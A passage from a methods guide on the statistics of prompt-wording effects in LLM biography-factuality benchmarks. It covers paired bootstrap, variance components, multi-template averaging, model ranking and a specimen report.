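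Rewording the judge's instructions also changed model rankings on some tasks. When a judge graded four models' answers to reading questions from SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth, depending on the wording. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.18. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used only 100 samples, so models with similar scores could easily have swapped places.

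An evaluator studying biography templates should freeze the judge's instructions along with the templates. Rescoring all the biographies with a second version of the instructions is a useful check. If the "Give me" template leads by one point with the first version and trails by one point with the second, the result depends on the judge's instructions.

### The paired bootstrap

Once the scores are in, the evaluator compares the templates person by person. For each person *i*, let

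dᵢ = precision with "Give me" − precision with "Tell me"

The mean of these differences is the gap between the templates. To see how much the gap depends on which people are on the list, the evaluator draws a new list of the same size at random from the original, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The mean difference for the new list is one simulated gap. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the simulated gaps form a 95% interval. This method is the paired bootstrap, which Amatya and colleagues used to compare their models.

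For example, if the differences for five people are +3, −2, 0, +5 and −1 points, the gap is their average, +1.0. One draw might contain +3, +3, 0, −1 and −2, which average 0.6. Another might contain +5, +5, +3, 0 and −1, which average 2.4. With so few people, the simulated gaps vary widely, so the interval is wide.

Pairing matters because precision varies far more between people than between templates. Suppose precision has a standard deviation of 30 points across 500 people, while the difference between two templates for the same person has a standard deviation of 10. The 95% interval would extend 3.7 points either side of the gap if the evaluator treated the two runs as separate groups of people, but only 0.9 points with pairing. Amatya and colleagues compared a trained model with its base model and first found an unpaired gain of 2.72 points, which was within the range that repeated evaluations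 of a single model could produce. A paired comparison on 190 prompts gave almost the same gain, 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15.

The evaluator then repeats the calculation for the control, subtracting the first "Tell me" run from the second. The table shows two invented outcomes for 500 people, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
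| "Give me" minus first "Tell me" run | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.1) | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Second "Tell me" run minus first | +0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | +0.9 (0.2 to 1.6) |
| "Give me" minus second "Tell me" run | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) | +0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2) |

In outcome 1, the control gap is close to zero and "Give me" scores higher than both "Tell me" runs, which is reasonable evidence for a wording effect of about one point. In outcome 2, two runs of the same request differ by 0.9 points, so the 1.2-point gap in the first row is not evidence of a wording effect. The evaluator should check whether the model or the scorer changed between the runs.

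The bootstrap alone would not have detected this. It accounts for noise that affects each person separately, but if an update raised every biography's score in one run, every simulated list would contain the same increase. A control can reveal such a shift, but a single control can also show a gap by chance, so it is better to run both templates several times and compare the gap between templates with the gaps among all the repeated runs.

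Repeats also make the test more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the first kind, which was usually the larger when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing their scores by question or averaging over answers. Either method alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the improvement for biographies may be different.

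With enough repeats, almost any rewording will produce a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Each version received 168,700 answers, and 87.0% were yes for the first and 94.8% for the second, a difference far too large to be chance. The dots may not be the only cause, since the paper in one place gives the second question as "Was he a great man?" Acharyya and colleagues argue that a test should allow for the differences that equivalent wordings normally produce. For a biography benchmark, the simplest way is to decide before scoring how large a gap would matter, such as one point. An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 points would then show a real effect that is too small to matter.

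A template can also change what biographies contain without changing their scores. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a test for this. Applied to one person, the test would take several biographies from each template and measure how similar in meaning those from the first template are to each other and to those from the second. It would then shuffle all the biographies into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ as much as the templates did. If this rarely happens, the template has probably changed the content. The test could detect a shift from career to family life, for instance, but it doesn't measure whether the facts are true.

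### People answered under only one template

The difference dᵢ is undefined when the model writes a person's biography with one template but declines with the other. Dropping these people without saying so would hide an effect on refusals. Suppose that, out of 500 people, the model writes about 430 with both templates, 30 only with "Tell me", 10 only with "Give me" and 30 with neither. Precision is 70% with either template for the 430 people, and 25% for the 40 people the model writes about with only one.

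| | "Tell me" | "Give me" |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies written | 460 | 440 |
| Precision for the 430 shared people | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| FActScore | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| Refusals counted as zero | 61.7% | 60.7% |

"Give me" scores 1.9 points higher on FActScore and one point lower if refusals count as zero, but precision is identical for the 430 people for whom both templates produced a biography. The evaluator should report all three comparisons. The paired bootstrap on those 430 people tests whether the biographies themselves differ in precision. For the other two scores, each bootstrap draw should sample from all 500 people, including those with refusals, and the evaluator should recalculate both templates' scores from the same draw.

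The refusals need a separate test, McNemar's exact test, which uses only the 40 people for whom the model answered one template but not the other. If wording made no difference, each of these people would be equally likely to have been answered under either template, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Counting such people across the two "Tell me" runs shows how many switch between an answer and a refusal without any rewording. If the evaluator runs each template five times, the share of runs answered for each person is more informative than a single yes or no.

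Answers that contain no checkable claims raise the same problem. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. When they excluded these answers instead, FAITH's precision on a set of general questions rose from 0.101 to 0.781. The evaluator has to choose one rule before scoring and apply it to every template.

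## How many templates to use and how to average them

Once several templates have passed the equivalence tests, an evaluator can average their scores. The number of templates needed depends on what the average is supposed to estimate.

### What the score stands for

If a benchmark defines its score as the result for the exact prompt "Tell me a bio of [name].", differences between templates are not an error in that score, because any other prompt would measure something else. But if the score is meant to show how factual a model's biographies are across the ways people ordinarily ask for them, any advantage or disadvantage that this prompt gives the model is part of the error.

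An evaluator can also define the score as the average over five named templates. That score has no template error either, but the result doesn't extend to other templates.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that those questions represent.

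### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator runs T templates on the same E people, R times each, and averages all the scores. If both the people and the templates stand for larger groups, the variance of that average is

V(template) / T + V(person) / E + V(person × template) / (E × T) + V(residual) / (E × T × R)

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. This is a short version of a formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which also has terms for the judge and the temperature. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners and exam questions both add noise to a student's mark.

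Template variance measures how much the choice of template raises or lowers the average score across all people, and only adding templates reduces its contribution. Person variance is large because models write far more accurate biographies of some people than others, and only adding people reduces its contribution. The person-by-template term covers template effects that differ between people, as when a wording raises precision for athletes and lowers it for judges. These effects average out over all person-template pairs. The residual covers differences between runs of the same request, including the scorer's inconsistency, and its contribution shrinks as the total number of biographies grows.

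For an invented example, let the standard deviations be 2 points for templates, 25 for people, 8 for the person-by-template term and 10 for the residual, with 500 people. One template run once gives

4/1 + 625/500 + 64/500 + 100/500 = 5.578

and a standard error of 2.36 points. The table compares other designs, and its last column repeats the calculation with a template standard deviation of only 0.5.

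| Design | Biographies | Standard error, template SD 2 | Standard error, template SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 500 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| One template, five repeats | 2,500 | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| Five templates | 2,500 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Ten templates | 5,000 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| One of five templates per person, at random | 500 | 1.54 | 1.28 |

With a template standard deviation of 2, repeating a single template five times barely reduces the standard error, because template variance makes up 72% of the total variance and repeats don't reduce it. Using five templates reduces the error much more for the same number of biographies. Going from five to ten helps less because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of people. The standard error would still be 1.12 with unlimited templates, and it would be 2 with one template and unlimited people.

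The standard error depends as much on which wordings the score is meant to cover as on the design. If the score covers only the exact sentence used, the first row's standard error falls from 2.36 to 1.26 with the same data.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of limit with LLM judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of questions, because extra questions do not reduce a judge's bias towards particular models.

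Ignoring such a term also makes confidence intervals misleading. Messing had LLM judges compare chatbot answers and calculated each 95% interval from a single combination of judge and instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and instructions tested. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons because the intervals were wider, whereas more data narrowed them around the result for one combination.

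### One template per person

For the last row of the table, the evaluator randomly assigns 100 of the 500 names to each of five templates. The model still writes one biography per person, as in an ordinary benchmark run, but averaging over five templates reduces the template term from 4 to 0.8. With ten templates and 50 people each, the standard error would be 1.41, which is slightly lower than with five templates run on everyone and requires a fifth as many biographies.

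This design measures differences between templates poorly because each template is tested on different people. The standard error of the gap between two templates would be about 4.0 points, compared with 0.8 if both covered all 500 people. An evaluator should assign templates at random to get a better average, but run every template on the same people to measure the wording effect.

Faghih and colleagues tested a related way to save money, using two wordings on half of the questions. On five of six benchmarks, every model's average in simulated subsamples was almost always within five points of its full-data value. The sixth benchmark had only 106 questions. But five points is a wide margin, and dropping half of the people makes the average less precise. In the invented example, the standard error would be 1.90 for 250 people with two of the five templates each, compared with 1.54 for 500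 people with one template each.

### Assumptions and weights

The formula assumes that the templates are a random sample of all the equivalent requests people might make. The five templates kept in the worked set all stay close to the 2023 wording, so they are not a random sample, and their variance probably understates the variation among real requests.

It also assumes that the effects are additive and independent. An update to the model or scorer during the run would break independence by shifting the scores of many biographies together.

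All the templates need to measure the same thing, because one faulty template can make a model look very sensitive to wording. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that prompt and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

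An equal-weight average treats all the templates as equally likely. If records of real requests show that one template is much more common, the evaluator can give it more weight, but unequal weights make the average less precise. With five templates weighted 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the template variance is multiplied by 0.40, the sum of the squared weights, compared with 0.20 for equal weights. The average is then as uncertain as an equal-weight average of 2.5 templates.

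Refusals complicate the averaging because FActScore leaves them out. If the evaluator pools all the biographies, a template that causes more refusals gets less weight. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating FActScore separately for each template and then averaging the results. But the formula for the standard error requires a score for every person, so it applies directly only if refusals count as zero or if the evaluator includes only people for whom the model wrote a biography under every template.

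### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot can show which term is largest before the full evaluation. Suppose it covers 100 people, five templates and two runs of each request, or 1,000 biographies. The evaluator estimates the residual variance from the differences between the two runs, then averages the runs and removes each person's and each template's average effect. The remaining variance is the person-by-template variance plus half the residual variance.

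To get the template variance, the evaluator first calculates the variance of the five template averages. If these are 61.0, 63.5, 59.8, 64.2 and 62.0, their variance is 3.22. Some of this is noise, because the averages would differ somewhat even if all the templates were equally good. With the variances from the example, the noise contributes (64 + 100/2) / 100 = 1.14. Subtracting it leaves a template variance of 2.08, or a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Statistical software can estimate all the terms together, even if some biographies are missing. Messing uses the R package lme4.

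The two runs are necessary because a single run cannot separate the person-by-template term from the residual. The second run also has to generate a new response, not return a stored copy of the first. When Anand had judges score the same answers three times, the service relaying the requests at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

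Five templates give a very imprecise estimate of template variance, however many people the pilot includes. The table gives the 95% range for the true standard deviation when the estimate is 2 points, assuming that template effects are normally distributed and other noise is negligible.

| Templates in the pilot | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
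| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 points |

A pilot with five templates can therefore show that wording has a large effect, but not that the effect is small. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is usually set to zero, but the templates may still have different effects.

The final confidence interval should reflect this uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator makes a claim about only the 500 people on the list, so person variance is not an error. With five templates, the standard error is 0.93. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a margin of 1.8 points, but the correct multiplier for a variance estimated from five templates is about 2.78, which gives 2.6 points. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty with a Bayesian model that calculates reliability over many plausible values of the variances instead of a single estimate.

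### ReliableEval

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) use simulation to find how many prompt versions to use. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable error (they suggest one percentage point with 90% confidence) and defines the set of permitted rewordings. An inexpensive reference model then answers the benchmark under many versions, 100 in their study, and the evaluator treats the average score across all of them as the true score.

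Next, the evaluator repeatedly draws a smaller number of versions, say five, and records how far their average is from the average of all 100, then does the same for six, seven and so on. The required number is the smallest for which the error stays within the margin often enough. The evaluator then runs all the models on that many randomly chosen versions and reports the average and the spread.

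Lior and colleagues applied this to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. Their 15 reported variances give a median standard deviation across versions of 1.7 points, close to the 2 points in the invented example. On each benchmark, one model had a much larger standard deviation, between 5.6 and 7.1 points. The required number of versions differed by model and benchmark. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was at least as high as for Llama-3.3-70B, so a smaller model may give a safe upper estimate of the number needed for a larger one from the same family.

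These figures include variation from sources other than wording. Lior and colleagues also reordered the options in the multiple-choice tests, and for each version of SimpleQA they drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. At an accuracy of 40%, that draw alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in accuracy. A biography evaluator should keep the list of people fixed while estimating the template effect.

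The method can never require more than 100 versions, because a draw of all 100 always matches the reference exactly. With a standard deviation of 7 points, it would require about 65 versions. If the 100 are only a sample of possible requests, the same precision would require about 190. The one-point margin is also meant to apply to the variance, but 0.01 is much too loose there because it is about twice the largest variance found.

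For biographies, a reference run of 100 templates and 500 people would produce 50,000 texts to fact-check, and few people could write 100 requests that are all equivalent. Lior and colleagues accept a wider margin of error when the budget is smaller. With a template standard deviation of 2 points, five templates would give a margin of about 1.8 points at 95% confidence, counting only the error from sampling templates.

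### PromptEval

ReliableEval runs every chosen version on the whole benchmark. PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, runs only a small part of the grid of templates and questions and predicts the rest. It treats some templates as easier for the model than others and some questions as harder, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

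P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

where θ is higher for a better template and β is higher for a harder question. With θ = 0.5, the model has a 73% chance on a question with β = −0.5 and a 27% chance on one with β = 1.5.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose pairs of template and question so that every template gets about the same number of questions, and every question about the same number of templates.
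2. Run those pairs and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed results most probable. This is a logistic regression, which takes a laptop a few seconds.
4. Estimate each template's score from its observed answers and the predicted probabilities for its missing ones.

Suppose a template was run on 20 of 100 questions and 15 answers were right, and the predictions for the other 80 average 0.68. Its estimated score is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.694.

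Predicting the missing answers helps because a template may score well only because it was tested on easy questions. The values of β correct for this, using results from the other templates. Most versions of PromptEval also describe each template by its features, such as punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results from one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

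Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks. They ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and used Mizrahi and colleagues' results for BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY, which had 136 to 259 templates per task. PromptEval estimated the distribution of template scores more accurately than simple averages over the same template-question pairs. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates from as many answers as two ordinary runs produce. Estimating the median template score often took only 200 answers, which in most cases was less than a hundredth of all template-question pairs. Estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more.

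PromptEval's benefit was smaller with only a fifth of the templates, which left 20 for MMLU. It would probably be smaller still with the five templates in the worked biography set. An evaluator who wants only the average can get it by randomly assigning templates to people, without a model. PromptEval is more useful for estimating how widely scores vary across many templates, and most people should then appear under at least two of them. If each person appears only once, the evaluator cannot tell a good template from one that was assigned well-known people.

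### When the outcome is a fraction of facts

The variance formula and ReliableEval work with any numerical score, including factual precision and F1@K. The residual variance will differ between people, because changing one label shifts the score more in a short biography than in a long one. The formula uses the average residual variance, so these differences matter little when every template covers the same people.

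PromptEval needs more adjustment because its standard form expects right or wrong answers. Lior and colleagues object that this limits the method's use for generated text. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest converting fractional scores to right or wrong with a threshold, chosen so that the number of scores above it roughly equals the sum of the original scores. For example, precisions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 3, so a threshold of 0.5 would fit because three scores are above it. But a template that raised a biography's precision from 0.7 to 0.9 would then appear to have no effect, which is a serious loss when the expected differences are a few points.

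They also suggest modeling the fractions with a Beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1. In simulations, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a simple Beta model recovered question difficulty almost perfectly from only two test takers when it received each one's probability of answering correctly instead of a single right or wrong answer. However, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) points out that a Beta model cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1 without an adjustment or extension. Short biographies often have a precision of exactly 1, and counting refusals as 0 adds many scores of exactly 0.

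A simpler option is to put the fractions directly into PromptEval's logistic regression, which can fit an average between 0 and 1 as well as a yes or no. The standard errors for yes/no data would then be wrong, so the evaluator should calculate new ones by resampling people. There appears to be no published test of this method on biographies.

Atomic facts cannot be treated as separate questions in PromptEval, because it assumes that each question can be asked under every template, and two templates can lead the model to state different facts about the same person. The standard version of PromptEval can estimate how the refusal rate varies across templates, because refusal is a yes/no outcome.

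### Choosing the number

A useful starting point is to use enough templates that they add no more error than the choice of people does. The number of templates, T, must then be at least V(template) divided by V(person)/E. In the invented example, 4 / 1.25 = 3.2, so four templates are enough. If the template standard deviation were 0.5 points, one would be enough. If it were 5.7 points, the upper end of the range from a five-template pilot, 26 would be needed. Because a small pilot cannot rule out a standard deviation that large, using all the templates that passed the equivalence tests is safer than dropping some because their scores looked similar.

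If the budget covers only one biography per person, assigning each person a random template from all the valid ones gives the best estimate of the average score. If some money is left over, running every template on 100 of the people also gives an estimate of the wording effect. A larger budget is better spent on adding people than on repeating biographies of the same people. In the example, 2,500 people with one of five templates each would give a standard error of 1.06, compared with 1.45 for 500 people who each get all five.

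Repeated runs also helped little in Messing's MMLU test. Running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on the estimated variances. That plan added questions until all 200 were in use, then added prompts. At the larger budgets, its error was about half that of running each question once with a single prompt.

Adding templates does not correct a scorer's errors. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, far more than any other source. If a pilot with a second judge shows a similar effect on biographies, the evaluator should spend the money on better scoring before adding a sixth template. One way to improve the scoring is to apply a cheap scorer to every biography and an expensive one to a random subset, then correct the cheap scorer's average by the mean difference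 between the two on that subset. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several scorers and uses a small initial sample to decide how to divide the budget among them.

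## Comparing models and reporting the result

If a wording makes every model's biographies two points more accurate, all the scores change but the ranking stays the same. A wording can change the ranking only if it helps some models more than others.

### Shared effects and interactions

A model's score with one template can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + template effect + model-by-template interaction + noise

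The template effect is the part of the wording effect that all models share, and the interaction is the part that differs between them. Subtracting model B's score from model A's with the same template cancels the overall average and the template effect:

A − B = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + noise

The part of the wording's effect that two models share cancels only if both receive the same template. In AlienBench, for example, "organism" raised every score compared with "creature", so testing half of the models with each word would have produced a misleading ranking.

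Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, give an example of a strong interaction. They reran part of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, with the same instructions in a different prompt layout. Average accuracy across six models and seven benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points. But on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3% while the other five models gained 1.7 to 5.0 points, moving Gemini from third place to last. Some of the original scores came from HELM's public leaderboard, so the layout may not be the only cause.

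An interaction is more likely to change the ranking when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Such swaps can look large in a crowded ranking. In *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku placed anywhere from 3rd to 18th depending on the prompt.

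### Two models, five templates

Suppose two models write biographies of the same 500 people with five templates and get these invented FActScores.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61 | 60 | 62 | 59 | 63 | 61.0 |
| Model B | 64 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 | 59.6 |
| A − B | −3 | +2 | +3 | −1 | +6 | +1.4 |

A benchmark that used only template 1 would rank B three points higher, and a significance test might support that ranking. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Testing more people would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to the wording of template 1.

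To test whether either lead holds across wordings, the evaluator treats the five score differences as the data. Their mean is 1.4 points and their standard deviation is 3.5. The standard error is 3.5/√5, or 1.57, and multiplying it by 2.78, the 95% multiplier for five templates, gives a margin of 4.4 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is therefore −3.0 to 5.8 points, so these scores don't establish a lead for either model across wordings.

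Noise explains little of this spread. The variance of the five differences is 12.3, and noise would contribute only about 0.7 of that at the levels assumed in the earlier 500-person example. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 27 templates to establish a lead of 1.4 points. With only five, the evaluator can still make the much narrower claim that A had the higher average over these templates.

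The calculation is a paired t-test with each template as one unit. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, applied it to 15 models that had answered MMLU's exam questions with 100 differently worded prompts. The ranking was stable with that many prompts. When they used the 57 exam subjects as the units, the models' possible ranks overlapped, so the choice of subjects mattered more than the wording. For biographies, the choice of people corresponds to the choice of exam subjects.

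For more than two models, Neuhof and Benjamini turn the pairwise tests into a range of possible ranks. If model C is compared with five others, and one is significantly better and three are significantly worse, C ranks second or third. The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, because some pairs will differ by chance. As when comparing templates, the evaluator can set a margin in advance and count one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than the margin.

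### Choosing a summary

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use the result. They define four quantities, with scores written as fractions:

AvgP = the average score over all templates

MaxP = the score with the model's best template

Saturation = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

Combined score = Saturation × MaxP

The table applies these to the two models and adds the worst template and the range, which Mizrahi and colleagues don't define.

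| Summary | Model A | Model B | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 61.0 | 59.6 | Describing general performance across ordinary wordings |
| Best template | 63 | 64 | Choosing a model for a product with one tuned request |
| Combined score | 61.7 | 61.2 | Choosing a model for a platform with many uses |
| Worst template | 59 | 57 | Planning for users whose wording nobody controls |
| Range | 4 | 7 | Showing how much the wording matters |

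B has the better maximum, but A is better on every other measure. The choice of summary measure mattered far more with the older models that Mizrahi and colleagues tested. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15.

The average score across templates suits most published biography benchmarks, because their readers want to know how a model performs with ordinary requests. The maximum suits a developer whose software will always use the same template. Mizrahi and colleagues advise such developers to check the chosen template on new examples, since it may have scored highest partly by luck. The combined score is harder to interpret because it is not the model's accuracy under any particular condition. The maximum and the worst case both depend on the number of templates, so they can be compared only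 between models tested on the same templates.

### Accessibility profiles

Even the worst template's score is an average over people, so it doesn't show how often a model gets a particular person's biography wrong when a user rephrases the request. In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues proposed reporting an "accessibility profile" instead of a single number. A question's accessibility is the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, and the profile shows how accessibility varies across a benchmark's questions.

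Two models with the same average can have very different profiles. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly with every wording and never gets the others right, while another has a 60% chance on every question with every wording. If A is a question's accessibility and a user tries k wordings, then

Access@k = the average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, the chance that at least one answer is right

Reliable@k = the average of Aᵏ, the chance that all k answers are right

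With five wordings, the first model scores 60% on both measures. The second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5. The second model would be better if someone checks each answer and can try again, but worse if nobody checks.

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword the questions, then screened the results with two other OpenAI models and an automatic test of whether each version implied the other. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the screening 97–98% of the time. Every question had at least five accepted wordings.

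For the median model, whether an answer was marked correct depended on the wording for 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU and 20–24% on three benchmarks of mathematics and tool use. The figure was 6% on SimpleQA, because most models got most of the questions wrong with every wording. Ranking the models by average accessibility instead of accuracy on the original wording changed their order little (Kendall correlation of 0.90 to 0.99).

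Among 118 pairs of models with average accessibility within two points of each other, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders 53% of the time. Reversals are to be expected when the averages are this close. With two wordings, for example, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than two points in both directions. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more reliable than Llama 3.1 8B but 9.3 points lower on Access@5, with almost the same average.

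The method needs answers that are either right or wrong, and Faghih and colleagues leave graded scores to future work. A biography evaluator could count a biography as a success if at least 80% of its facts are supported, then report the share of people for whom the model succeeds with every template, only some, or none. A small change, such as from 79% to 81%, would then count as a reversal, so this measure also needs a control that repeats the same template for an equal number of runs.

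### Selective reporting

An evaluator with several prompt templates can report the most convenient result. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can do this without intending to mislead, for example by reporting the result from whichever prompt worked best during development.

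Choosing the best template on the test data inflates the score. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the template on one group of biography subjects and reporting the score on another. Aali and colleagues similarly withheld HELM's test questions from the software that tuned their prompts.

Giving each model a different template can change a ranking as well as a score. In the invented example, someone could report a six-point lead for A by using A's best template and B's worst, or a five-point lead for B by doing the reverse. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested how much prompt choice could change the ranking of six embedding models, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as search. It used about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. When one model, bge-large, had its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth to third place. When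 one model had its best prompts and the others had their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last.

However, *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that a company choosing a model should tune the prompt for each candidate, because it will use a tuned prompt in its product. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues tuned instructions for five models on eight datasets, using training and validation data separate from the test data. The models' rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.23. The researchers didn't repeat the tuning, and five models form only ten pairs, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

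Tuning the prompt for each model is fair if evaluators give every model the same search effort and report that the prompts differ. Each tuned biography request would also need to pass the equivalence tests, because an automated search for high factual precision may find a wording that produces only obvious facts or more refusals.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, takes a similar position. It calls for scoring every model with the same method, but whether the prompts must match depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

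Dropping templates after seeing the scores is harder for a reader to detect. Without templates 1 and 4, A's average lead in the example would grow from 1.4 to 3.7 points. If a template turns out to have a real fault, the evaluator should report results both with and without it.

Publishing the list of templates in advance helps, but preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, and anyone can run a released model before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out this weakness and proposes registering a plan for the next model, which nobody can run yet. A biography evaluator could likewise publish the templates now and apply them to models released later.

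Finally, a developer may have trained a model on the benchmark's exact wording. The International Network's guidance warns that training on a benchmark's format can raise scores. In the invented example, B scores 64 with template 1 and averages 58.5 with the other four, while A gets 61 either way. Such training would produce B's pattern, but an ordinary interaction between model and template could too. Real benchmarks show similar gaps. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four older OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. An evaluator can make such training harder by keeping a few templates private until after the test.

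### Cost and comparison with older results

The main objections to using several templates are that they cost more and that the new average is not comparable with older scores.

Running five templates on everyone costs five times as much, and each added template helps less. For one safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Assigning one random template to each person avoids the extra cost, but every model should then receive the same template for the same person, so that wording effects the models share still cancel out in the comparison.

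The evaluator can include the original sentence in the set and report its score separately, so that readers can compare it with earlier scores if the people, scorer and evidence are also the same. Readers can use the average across the set for the broader claim. The difference between the original sentence's score and the average also shows whether that sentence favours a particular model.

### A specimen report

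There is no settled format for reporting wording effects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that reported how much of the variance came from the prompt.

The following report uses the scores from the example. All its details are invented.

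| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Model A, version of 3 November 2026; model B, version of 10 November 2026 |
| People | 500, the same for both models and all templates |
| Templates | Five, frozen on 12 November before scoring; none dropped |
| Generation | Greedy decoding; no system prompt; limit of 2,000 tokens, which no answer reached |
| Main score | FActScore, chosen before scoring; no penalty for short answers |
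| Scorer | Code version 2.1; judge model J, version of 1 October 2026; English Wikipedia as of 1 September 2026 |
| Refusals | Labelled by model J, with 200 labels checked by hand |
| Same-template control | Second run of the original template: A 61.3, B 63.8 |

| Template | A | B | A − B | Facts per biography, A / B | Declined, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a bio of [name]. (original) | 61 | 64 | −3 | 38 / 31 | 5% / 13% |
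| Give me a bio of [name]. | 60 | 58 | +2 | 39 / 36 | 6% / 8% |
| Write a bio of [name]. | 62 | 59 | +3 | 41 / 37 | 7% / 7% |
| Please give me a bio of [name]. | 59 | 60 | −1 | 38 / 35 | 6% / 9% |
| I need a bio of [name]. | 63 | 57 | +6 | 37 / 36 | 6% / 8% |
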